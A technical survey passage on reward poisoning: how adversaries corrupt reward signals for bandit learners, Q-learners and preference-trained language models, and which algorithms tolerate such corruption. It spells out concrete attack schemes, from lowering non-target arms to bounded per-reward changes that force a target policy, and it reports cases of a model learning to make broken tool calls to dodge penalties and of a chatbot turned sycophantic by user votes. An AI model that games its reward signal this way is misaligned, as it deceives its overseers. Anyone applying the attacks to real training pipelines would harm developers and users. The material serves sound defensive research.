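# Corrupted reward signals: how adversaries inject them, how they are detected, and how many can be tolerated

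## Reward signals, who can alter them, and how corruption is measured

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring its actions. The system, called the agent or the learner, takes an action, receives a number called the reward signal, and shifts towards actions that have brought high numbers. A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Recommender systems, robots and chatbots all learn this way, at least in part.

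Standard learning rules take the reward as given, so anyone who can change it can change what the system learns. In reward poisoning, an adversary deliberately alters reward signals during training to change the resulting policy, often towards a particular behaviour called the target policy. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security in reinforcement learning, give the simple example of a rival who switches a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1.

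*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday, hypothetical example, in which a chatbot learns from live conversation. It opens with "Hello! You look pretty!", and software scores the sentiment of the user's reply as the reward. Most people thank it, which counts as a positive reward. A hostile user can corrupt the reward without breaking into any system, simply by replying angrily. The software correctly scores the anger as negative, and the chatbot becomes a little less likely to compliment the next person.

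### How rewards become behaviour

The simplest setting is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner chooses one of several arms and receives a reward for that arm only. Suppose the chatbot can open with a compliment or a plain greeting. Four in five users thank it for the compliment (+1) and the fifth is annoyed (−1), so the compliment has an average reward of 0.6. The plain greeting has an average reward of 0.5. The difference of 0.1 is called the gap.

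The learner has to estimate the gap from noisy rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) describe a standard procedure for this, active arm elimination, in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. The procedure tries the arms in turn and keeps a running average of each arm's rewards. Each average has a margin of error that shrinks roughly as √(log T / n) after n tries in a run of T rounds. Once one arm's average is below another's by more than the sum of their margins, the procedure permanently drops the lower arm. The number of tries needed to drop an arm is proportional to log T divided by the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 needs 25 times as many tries as a gap of 0.5.

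The usual score for a learner is its regret, the true reward it has lost compared with the best policy. If the chatbot uses the plain greeting in 100 of its first 1,000 conversations, its expected regret is 100 × 0.1 = 10. A good bandit algorithm makes most of its mistakes early, so its regret then grows very slowly. A learner that has settled on the wrong arm loses another 0.1 on average in every later conversation.

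A Markov decision process extends the bandit problem by letting each choice affect the situation in which the learner makes the next. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, rewards, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that sets how much future reward counts. The next state depends only on the present state and action. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of five states as their running example. The learner moves left or right, each move carries a penalty of 0.1, and the goal at one end gives a reward of 1. To do well, the learner has to accept several small losses for a later gain.

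Q-learning is a common way to learn in such a process. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the learner has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The expression in brackets is the new estimate of the step's value minus the old table entry. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values, and the best policy is to take the action with the highest entry in each state.

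The update includes future value through the maximum, so a reward spreads backwards to earlier steps. In Murphy's example of a small grid with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, a reward of 1 at the last step sets that step's entry to 1 in the first episode. The entry one step earlier becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the one before that becomes 0.81 in the third. A false reward spreads the same way. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary adds an amount δ to r, and the learner receives only the sum r + δ, so it cannot tell which part came from the environment.

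Language models also need a reward model, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

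The reward model gives each answer a score. Raters are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labelled pairs. If the better answer currently scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is 0.88, and an honest label produces a loss of 0.13. A flipped label produces a loss of 2.13 and pushes the two scores together about seven times as hard as the honest label pushes them apart. Training corrects most strongly where a label contradicts the current scores, which is sensible as long as the labels are honest.

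Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. For tasks with a checkable result, developers can use a verifier, a program that scores an output by a fixed test, such as whether the answer is correct. In each case, a person or a machine produces the signal, which must then be transmitted to the training process.

### Where an adversary can stand

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on customers' behaviour. Software on the customer's side turns interactions into a signal, data pipelines carry the signal to the training loop, the loop adjusts the model's weights, and a new version can go live about every five hours. In a system like this, an adversary could alter the signal at its source, in transit, or at the machine that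 computes the reward.

The source is the easiest to reach, because the system is open to users. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly searches for terms that trigger a rival's advertisement but never clicks on it, so that the platform's bandit algorithm rates the advertisement as worthless. Fake restaurant reviews work similarly. For language models, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary with only an ordinary user's privileges, who chooses the prompts and the votes while the model generates every response. The angry user in the chatbot example also belongs here. Such users see little beyond their own conversations and can lie only about the interactions they take part in.

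An adversary with access to the channel that carries rewards, or to the store that holds them, can alter other people's rewards. Zhang and colleagues formalise this position. Their adversary sits between environment and learner, knows how the environment works, and observes the current Q-table, the state, the action and the true reward before choosing δ, the change to the reward. Only future randomness is hidden from it. Hardly any real attacker would know so much. The assumption is useful for proving safety, because a learner that withstands this adversary also withstands those that know less and have the same limit on their changes. But a successful attack under this assumption is weaker evidence of practical danger. Lei and colleagues list network links and cloud computing among the weak points of reinforcement learning, but their concern is the theft of private data, and someone who can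 read traffic cannot always change it.

In the remaining position, the attacker controls the machine that produces the reward. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on an untrusted simulator. A verifier that runs on a stranger's computer poses the same problem. Encrypting the connection would not help in either case, because the reward is already false when it leaves the machine.

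### Noise, bad design and corruption

Rewards are often wrong even without an adversary. Some users are in a bad mood, and a single reply is weak evidence of how well an opener works. These errors average out over many replies. After 100 replies to the compliment, the chatbot's estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.08, and after 10,000 the standard error is 0.008. Jackson and colleagues found that their signal from live users was noisy in this way, and they needed large batches to make progress.

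If one reply in ten comes from hostile users, who answer every compliment with anger and otherwise behave like everyone else, the compliment's average falls to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44. This is below the plain greeting's 0.5, and more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong order. With these numbers, any hostile share above 6.25% reverses the order. The reversal happens because the errors all lower the average of the same opener. The same number of angry replies spread evenly over both openers would lower both averages without changing their order.

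Errors from a badly specified reward also fail to average out, even though everyone involved may be honest. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of several likely causes, since votes can favour agreeable answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in production, found other biases in user votes. Users often don't vote when the model asks a clarifying question, and they tend to vote at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks or good night. The developers used their models of user votes only to rank candidate answers, not as a direct optimisation target.

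The learner can also find and exploit a flaw in the reward rule without an adversary. When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Counting those calls as failures fixed the problem. Repairing the rule works much less well against an adversary, who can adapt to the new rule.

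Deliberate corruption and innocent error are less distinct in the mathematics than in practice, because a guarantee against every adversary with a given budget also covers innocent errors of the same total size. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that is temporarily less pleasant because of construction next door. But even a mild bias, if it affects every vote, eventually adds up to more than any fixed budget.

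### Stored data and live feedback

The timing of the attack also matters. If the rewards are in a finished dataset, the adversary can look at all of them before choosing which to change, so Zhang and colleagues consider this the easier attack. The defender can also inspect the whole dataset before training on it.

With live feedback, the adversary must act before the rest of the data exists, but can respond to what the learner has learned so far. The corruption also affects which data the learner collects. Once the chatbot stops complimenting users, those who would have thanked it have no compliments to respond to, so it never receives the honest feedback that would correct the error.

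Real systems often learn from both old records and fresh experience. Q-learning can use both, and many versions keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learner samples repeatedly, so a single false reward can enter many updates. Providers of language models collect votes from live users and retrain periodically. The cycle may take hours, as at Cursor, or much longer.

### Four measures of corruption

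How much corruption can a learner bear? Researchers have answered in at least four different units. Take 1,000 conversations with the chatbot.

The size limit B is the most by which the adversary can change any single reward. (Zhang and colleagues write Δ, which others use for the gap.) With B = 0.1, the adversary can lower a thank-you worth 1 only to 0.9, but it may lower all 1,000 rewards this way. Lowering the thank-you to −1, the reward for anger, requires B = 2.

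The total budget C is the sum of the sizes of all the changes over the run. A budget of C = 100 lets the adversary switch 50 rewards from +1 to −1, or lower 1,000 rewards by 0.1 each. For preference labels, C is the number of labels the adversary flips.

Papers define C differently. Lykouris and colleagues have the adversary set altered rewards for all arms before the learner draws one, and they count the largest change in the round. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count only changes to rewards that the learner receives. If the adversary lowers the reward for the compliment by 0.8 and the chatbot uses the plain greeting, the round adds 0.8 to C under the first definition and nothing under the second. Lykouris and colleagues also compute regret from the altered rewards, while *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) uses the standard measure of regret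 for bandits. This choice can change the measured regret by up to 2C, which matters only when C is large.

The corrupted fraction ε is the share of reward signals that the adversary controls. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses it in this sense, for the share of time steps at which the learner receives a corrupted reward. With ε = 0.05, the adversary controls 50 of 1,000 rewards. ε does not specify how much the adversary can change each reward.

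The last measure is the number of faulty sources. Suppose n = 10 raters score every conversation and f = 2 of them are faulty. Those two may report anything in all 1,000 conversations and may coordinate their false reports. Such sources are called Byzantine in distributed computing. But the aggregator, the component that combines the reports, always has eight honest reports on each conversation.

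Three attacks with the same total show how far the first three measures can diverge:

| Attack on 1,000 rewards | Largest change (B) | Total (C) | Share changed (ε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower every reward by 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100% |
| Switch 50 rewards from +1 to −1 | 2 | 100 | 5% |
| Lower one reward by 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% |

A proof that a learner is safe whenever B is below 0.5 covers only the top row. A proof for ε up to 10% covers only the other two rows, provided it allows changes of any size.

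A known ε limits C to at most B × ε × T over T rewards, but this limit grows with the length of the run. If 5% of rewards are false and each can move by 2, C can reach 100 in a run of 1,000 rewards and 100,000 in a run of a million. A guarantee that regret grows in proportion to C is reassuring when C stays at 100. It is almost no use against a constant fraction of false rewards, because it permits losses that grow as fast as the run.

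Sometimes ε and f cannot be converted into each other. Suppose that ten raters supply 100 labels each and 5% of the labels are false. If one rater supplied all 50 false labels, then f = 1. If an intruder changed five labels from each rater, then f = 10 and every source is corrupted, although 95% of the labels are still correct.

Different tactics also suit different measures of corruption. In Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' attack, the adversary changes the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a competent learner does less and less often. The total change therefore stays small relative to T, even if some individual changes are large. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues had to replace one of the conditions in their theorem to connect their result with that of Zhang and colleagues, who cap each change.

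Which measure fits a given system is partly an empirical question. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples in a training corpus, not their share. If the same holds for preference labels, doubling the amount of honest data halves ε but provides no extra protection.

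## Attacking a bandit algorithm, and algorithms that bear a limited total of corruption

The hostile users in the chatbot example needed a little over 6% of the conversations to reverse the learner's preference. An adversary who can alter any reward in transit needs a far smaller share, which shrinks as the run gets longer. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, calculated how much such an adversary must change the rewards to attack two popular bandit algorithms.

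Like the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, their attacker sits between the environment and the learner. In each round it sees the chosen arm and the reward, subtracts an amount α from the reward, and passes on the result. Its target is an arm other than the best one, and it succeeds if the learner pulls that arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards.

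### Lowering the other arms is cheap

Suppose first that the attacker knows the true average reward of every arm. It can then use what Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts that arm's lead over the target in average reward, plus a small margin. In the chatbot example, the compliment averages 0.6 and the plain greeting 0.5. An attacker who wants the plain greeting to win subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every compliment, so that compliments appear to average 0.4. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the plain greeting has the highest average reward, and a good algorithm will quickly find that out.

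The attacker changes the reward only when the learner tries a compliment. An algorithm with regret of order log T tries an apparently inferior arm only on the order of log T times, so the total corruption is also of order log T. If the chatbot tries 2,000 compliments in a million conversations, the total corruption is 400. Ten times as many conversations would raise that total by about a sixth.

The attacker could instead add 0.2 to the reward for every plain greeting. This also makes the greeting look best, but the learner then uses it in almost every conversation, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time. The changes total nearly 200,000 over a million conversations and nearly 2 million over ten million.

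Subtracting a fixed amount A from every non-target reward works only if A exceeds the largest lead that any arm's true average has over the target's. A real attacker would rarely know these averages, so Jun and colleagues designed attacks that estimate the necessary change from the rewards the attacker intercepts.

Their first victim is ε-greedy. In round t this algorithm pulls a random arm with probability ε_t, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far. Each time it pulls a non-target arm, the attacker makes the smallest change that brings the arm's average down to the target's average minus 2β(N), where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the target and

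β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/(3δ)) )

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, K is the number of arms and δ is a small allowed probability of failure. β(N) is the margin of error for an average of N rewards. The attacker needs twice this margin because the target's average may be too high by β now and too low by β later. This keeps the target's average the highest, so the learner pulls the target in every round that isn't a random experiment. If ε_t falls in proportion to 1/t, as is usual, there are about log T random experiments, so the total corruption is again of order log T.

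The second algorithm attacked is UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each arm an index equal to the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus of 3σ√(log t / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. The bonus grows slowly while an arm is not being pulled, so UCB eventually pulls it again. The attacker lowers a non-target arm's average by a further Δ₀, and UCB will not pull that arm again until the bonus has made up the difference. Solving for n gives a limit of 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² pulls for each non-target arm.

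Jun and colleagues simulated both attacks on two arms with normally distributed rewards. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the attack made ε-greedy pull the inferior target arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack. UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack, but only 156 times without it. The results of these toy experiments agree with the theory.

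The UCB result assumes that a single change can be as large as the attacker likes, which would not be true in many applications. With σ = 0.1, the bonus of an arm with two pulls reaches 0.85 by round 10 million, so the attacker has to push the arm's average more than eight standard deviations below the target's. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, made further use of this freedom with an attack in which the push grows with every pull. The changes total only about √(log T), which Zuo proved to be nearly the least possible against UCB. Against ε-greedy, the total must still be of order log T, because the attacker can't prevent the random experiments.

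Attacking UCB takes more total corruption if honest and altered rewards must both lie between 0 and 1. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that UCB then pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, once t is large enough, whatever rewards it receives. For two arms and 10 million rounds, that means at least 15 pulls of each arm, compared with 2 pulls of the non-target arm under Jun and colleagues' attack. Under this restriction, an attacker needs total corruption of order log T to defeat UCB. The same order of corruption is enough to defeat any algorithm with logarithmic regret, by replacing every non-target reward with 0. The next section covers stricter limits on the size of each change.

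### Why efficient learners fail

A learner with low regret must soon stop trying arms that look inferior. Its estimates for those arms then rest on perhaps a few hundred rewards in a run of millions, so an attacker who controls those rewards can control the outcome. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule, adapted from earlier work. If an algorithm has regret R without an attack, an attacker who sees each choice can force regret proportional to T by changing the rewards by a total proportional to R. The better an algorithm does on honest data, the less corruption an attacker needs to subvert it.

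Active arm elimination, the procedure described in the previous section, is an extreme case because it never retries an arm it has dropped. An adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T rounds at the start. ε-greedy keeps experimenting, but less and less often. With ε_t = 1/t, as in the simulation, it makes an average of 0.7 random experiments between rounds one million and two million.

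Elimination and UCB are also vulnerable because they choose arms by a fixed formula. An adversary who knows the past rewards can compute which arm comes next and change rewards only in the rounds when the algorithm will pull the best arm.

### Parallel learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues designed an algorithm to tolerate a limited total of corruption. Their adversary knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm but has to act before the learner draws one, so the learner can defend itself by choosing at random.

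A simple repair works if the learner knows C, the most by which the adversary can change rewards in total. The adversary can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its margin of error. Elimination then keeps the best arm with high probability. In the chatbot example with C = 50, C/n falls below 0.05 only after 1,000 tries of each opener, and until then the learner can't separate two openers whose average rewards differ by 0.1. The wider margin slows the learner even when nobody attacks.

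The next step is to run two copies of arm elimination, one fast and one slow. Each round goes to the slow copy with probability 1/C and otherwise to the fast one, and only the copy that gets the round chooses the arm and learns from the reward. The adversary can't tell which rounds will go to the slow copy, so if its changes total C, the slow copy receives about 1 of that total on average. With probability 1 − δ, the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 while it is exploring, regardless of C. For δ = 0.01 this limit is 7.6. The slow copy can tolerate this much corruption with slightly wider margins.

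When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop it too. The fast copy may settle on the wrong arm, but only until the slow copy has gathered enough data to drop that arm.

For an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues use about log T copies, which they call layers. Layer ℓ receives a round with probability 2^(−ℓ), and any arm it drops is also removed from every layer that receives rounds more often. If C is 100, layer 7 receives one round in 128 and less than 1 unit of corruption on average, so it behaves almost as it would on uncorrupted data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about 1/Δ² rewards to drop an arm with gap Δ, and collecting them takes roughly C/Δ² rounds in total. If the learner loses Δ in each of those rounds, the total loss is about C/Δ.

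The full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order

Σ [ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) / Δ ] · log(KT/δ)

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, each with its own gap Δ. For any fixed C this grows only with powers of log T. The same is true if C itself grows in proportion to log T, which is enough corruption to make ordinary elimination drop the best arm for good. But C comes multiplied by K, by 1/Δ and by two logarithms. With two arms, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, each unit of C adds about 7,300 to the bound, even if the constant that the notation hides is only 1. The worst possible regret in that run is 100,000, so the guarantee becomes empty at C = 14.

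### Adding C instead of multiplying by it

Gupta, Koren and Talwar removed most of these factors in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length and estimates the gaps afresh in each one. In the next epoch, it pulls each arm with probability inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap, so arms that look terrible still get a few pulls instead of being dropped.

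The estimates depend directly only on the epoch just finished. Corruption can mislead the learner in the following epoch, but its influence then falls by a factor of about 8 per epoch, while the most pulls that any one arm can receive in an epoch grow by a factor of 4. The damage therefore halves from one epoch to the next, and its sum stays proportional to the original corruption. The resulting regret is of order

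K·C + Σ (log T / Δ) · log((K/δ) · log T)

C no longer multiplies the regret that learning incurs without corruption. But the constants suit the proof more than practice. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, BARBAR's first epoch alone lasts about 21,000 rounds.

No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order C. The proof in the same paper uses only two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary flips a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it comes up heads, so the total corruption is C on average. During these rounds, each arm is equally likely to give 1 or 0, so the learner can't tell which is better. Averaged over the two possible arrangements of the arms, it picks the wrong one half the time and loses C. This holds even if the learner knows C in advance.

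Measured by the rewards it received, the learner lost nothing in these 2C rounds, because both arms gave rewards equally often. Regret counted in corrupted rewards is therefore a more lenient measure. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) uses this measure and gives an algorithm with a bound of R + √(C·R), up to a constant on the second term, where R is the bound for honest data. With R = 1,000 and C = 10,000, the bound is about 4,200, which is less than C. Exp3, an older algorithm designed for wholly adversarial rewards, keeps this kind of regret to about √T for any C. Neither result contradicts the lower bound, because converting to regret in true rewards adds a term of order C.

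The right measure depends on what the altered reward represents. A fake review doesn't reflect any real diner's experience, so the true rewards should count. But if construction next door spoils dinner, the diner did have a worse experience, so the lower reward should count.

### The bounds of 2025

BARBAR's factor of K arises because an adversary can use its whole budget in one epoch to make the best arm look worthless, so that all the arms look about equally good. BARBAR then pulls every arm equally often in the next epoch, which becomes K times as long. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the epoch lengths in advance, so the adversary can't change them, and gives the spare pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. The resulting algorithm, BARBAT, has regret of order C + Σ log²T/Δ, apart from a term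 that doesn't grow with T once T is large. It doesn't require C or T as inputs.

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, report that an earlier algorithm has a bound of the same form, and try to remove one of the two logarithms. They analyse SAMBA, an existing algorithm that keeps a probability for each arm and shifts it a little after each reward. The next probabilities depend only on the present ones and the latest reward, so each corrupted reward enters the calculation once. The learner can undo its effect in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the size of the change. SAMBA's regret is of order (K log T + C)/Δ.

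Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ counts as a constant. When Δ is 0.1, C/Δ is ten times C. The step size must also be below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's average reward. If r* is 0.6 and Δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2, but a learner can't compute this limit without the value of Δ.

Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021, already achieves C + Σ log T/Δ once its regret is converted to true rewards. It has to solve an optimisation problem in every round, whereas BARBAT and SAMBA need only simple arithmetic. So the advances of 2025 mainly reduced computation, though BARBAT is also easier to extend to settings such as several agents learning together.

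### Why a cheap attack does not break these bounds

Jun and colleagues can subvert a learner with total corruption of order log T, which seems to conflict with BARBAR's guarantee that the damage is at most a multiple of the total corruption. If both results are right, how can so little corruption cause regret proportional to T?

The two definitions of C from the previous section explain this. For Jun and colleagues' attacker, C counts only changes to the arm that it has seen the learner pull. BARBAR's adversary commits to its changes before the draw, and C counts them whether or not the learner pulls the altered arm. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each compliment. If it can see the chatbot's choice, it alters 2,000 rewards, and C is 400. If it must commit in advance against a learner that chooses at random, it has to lower the compliment's reward in all million rounds,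 and C is 200,000. BARBAR's bound then exceeds the worst possible regret of 100,000, so it would hold even if the learner failed completely.

The right model depends on the adversary's position. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are with hostile users. These users see the opener before they reply, but they in effect follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "angry at compliments, pleased with plain greetings". The bounds for an adversary that commits early therefore apply, and with rewards between −1 and 1, C is at most 100. An intruder in the data channel can choose which conversations to corrupt after seeing the opener, so those bounds don't apply.

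### When the adversary sees the choice first

Wang and colleagues find that some protection remains possible against this stronger adversary. With a known budget C, elimination with the wider margins has regret of order Σ log T/Δ + K·C. The factor K is unavoidable against this adversary. For example, suppose one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the adversary reports 0 whenever the learner pulls the good arm. The learner receives only zeros until it has pulled the good arm more than C times. After K·C rounds of zeros, at least one arm has been pulled at most C times, and that arm could be the good one. In that case, the learner loses at least (K − 1)·C before it receives any useful information.

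This is consistent with the general rule that an attack needs only about as much corruption as the learner's ordinary regret. A learner that prepares for total corruption C explores so much that its regret on honest data already includes a term of order K·C, so an attacker must use more than C to break it.

If the learner doesn't know C, the achievable guarantees are much weaker. Suppose that an algorithm has regret of order T^α on uncorrupted data and T^α + C^β under attack. By the general rule, an attack of size C = T^α can force regret of order T, so C^β = T^(αβ) must be at least T, and β must be at least 1/α. For an algorithm with regret of order √T on uncorrupted data, the added regret is therefore at least of order C². If an algorithm's regret on uncorrupted data grows only as a power of log T, no fixed power of C can bound the regret that an attack adds. Wang and colleagues' own algorithm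 has regret of order √(KT) + K·C², up to logarithms. Total corruption of about √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds, can be enough to force regret of order T on such a learner.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds the same barrier in linear bandits, where each arm has a list of features and the average reward is a weighted sum of them. When C is unknown, the paper's guarantee covers only C below √T. A lower bound shows that, up to logarithmic factors, this limit applies to any algorithm with the best possible regret on honest data.

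The following table leaves out constants, minor terms and the allowance for failure.

| Algorithm | Adversary acts | Needs to know C | Regret in true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layered elimination (2018) | Before the draw | No | K·C·log²T · Σ 1/Δ |
| BARBAR (2019) | Before the draw | No | K·C + Σ log²T/Δ |
| Tsallis-INF (2021) | Before the draw | No | C + Σ log T/Δ |
| BARBAT (2025) | Before the draw | No | C + Σ log²T/Δ |
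| SAMBA (2025) | Before the draw | No | C/Δ + K·log T/Δ |
| Elimination with wider margins (2024 analysis) | After the draw | Yes | K·C + Σ log T/Δ |
| The same in phases (2024) | After the draw | No | K·C² + √(KT) |

### Checking a few rewards

All these guarantees become useless when C is proportional to T, for instance when an intruder can rewrite every reward. Rangi and colleagues get around this by letting the learner pay, in any round, to see the true reward through a secure channel or an audit.

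Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, explores first and then commits. It checks every reward during exploration, which continues until the probability of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1/T. It then pulls only the chosen arm and ignores all further rewards, so corrupting them has no effect. The expected number of checks is of order Σ log T/Δ², regardless of the attacker's budget, and regret is of order Σ log T/Δ, the same as without an attack. For the chatbot, with a gap of 0.1 and a million conversations, log T/Δ² is about 1,400. Even if the hidden constant were 10, the learner would check only 1.4% of the rewards.

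Rangi and colleagues also proved that the learner cannot manage with many fewer checks. If the number grows more slowly than log T, some attack pushes regret above the order of log T. A variant called Secure-UCB needs the same order of checks but mixes exploration with exploitation, which avoids the small risk that Secure-ETC is still exploring when the run ends.

A gap of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many checks as a gap of 0.1, so a learner with a fixed allowance of N checks may run out. Against an unlimited attacker, its worst-case regret is at least of order T·√(K/N), so halving the regret takes four times as many checks.

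If the attacker also has a limited budget and must commit before the learner draws an arm, the learner can combine the two defences. Secure-BARBAR uses its checks to form a trusted estimate for each arm, then limits how far the average of the unchecked rewards can stray from that estimate. Up to logarithms, its regret is K times the smaller of C and T·√(K/N), plus the ordinary regret from learning. With two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the checks start to help once C exceeds about 14,000. Rangi and colleagues left open whether a similar scheme can work efficiently against an attacker who sees each choice when the learner doesn't know C.

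Checking also requires that a true reward exists somewhere. If an intruder altered a click in transit, the web server's log may still hold the original, but if a hostile user typed an angry reply, an audit of the channel will only confirm that the user sent it. The operator would then need a different trusted source, such as raters it has recruited itself, and their taste may differ from that of honest users. Secure-ETC is also weak in a live product because it assumes that the true averages never change. Once it has committed to an opener, it keeps using it even if honest users grow tired of it.

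## Steering a Q-learner with small changes to each reward

Zhang and colleagues let their attacker change every reward by at most B, whereas several of the bandit attacks relied on a few large changes. The total C can then grow without limit, so the guarantees in the previous section offer no protection. The victim is the Q-learner from the first section, which usually takes the action with the highest table entry but sometimes tries a random one.

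### How far small changes can move the table

Let Q* be the table that the learner would reach with honest rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved that, whatever the attacker does, every entry ends up within B/(1−γ) of its true value:

Q*(s, a) − B/(1−γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + B/(1−γ)

The proof compares the real learner with two imaginary ones that go through the same states and actions. One receives the true reward plus B at every step, and the other receives the true reward minus B. All three start from the same table. In the Q-learning update, a higher reward or a higher entry for the next state can only raise the new entry, so the real learner's entries always stay between those of the imaginary learners. A constant bonus or penalty just defines another reward function, so the imaginary learners face no adversary and their tables converge. An extra B at every step is worth B + γB + γ²B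 + … = B/(1−γ), so the two tables converge to Q* + B/(1−γ) and Q* − B/(1−γ).

The proof relies on the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge and applies only to the long run. A learner may lose a lot of reward before its Q-values converge.

The attacker has to change the order of the entries to change the policy. At worst, it lowers the best action's entry by B/(1−γ) and raises a rival's by the same amount. The order survives if 2B/(1−γ) is smaller than the gap between the two actions, measured in Q*, which includes future rewards. The learner therefore still finds the best policy if

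B < (1−γ)/2 × (the smallest gap in any state)

An attacker with a particular target policy faces a further obstacle. It has to reverse the order in every state where the target action is not the best one, so it fails if even one of those states holds out. It cannot enforce the target policy if

B < (1−γ)/2 × (the largest gap between the best action and the target action)

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the target policy requires a wrong action in two states, with gaps of 1 and 4. The thresholds are then 0.05 and 0.2. An attacker with B = 0.1 may mislead the learner in the first state, but B is below the second threshold, so the attacker can't keep the learner on the target policy in both states.

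A learner can't observe the true gaps between action values, but if B is known, the same bound can be used to check the gaps in its Q-table. Once the table has settled, an action that leads another by more than 2B/(1−γ) must also have the higher true value. With γ = 0.9 and B = 0.01, that threshold is 0.2.

Restricting rewards to a fixed range doesn't satisfy either condition. If legal rewards span a range of width R and the attacker can substitute any legal value, then B = R. No gap can exceed R/(1−γ), so both thresholds are at most R/2. The guarantee therefore never covers an angry user who turns a +1 into a −1. It suits an intruder who must keep each change small to avoid detection.

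### When an attack is certain to work

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that succeeds whenever B is large enough. The attacker first designs the table it wants the learner to have. In each state where it cares about the choice, it raises the target action's entry by B/(1+γ) and lowers every other entry by the same amount. It then works out which false rewards would produce this table. The change to an action's reward has to account for the change in that action's entry and the discounted change in the next state's value. Together these come to at most B/(1+γ) + γB/(1+γ) = B, so the attacker never exceeds its limit.

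The target action gains 2B/(1+γ) on its rivals. It becomes the best action in every such state if

B > (1+γ)/2 × (the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best action)

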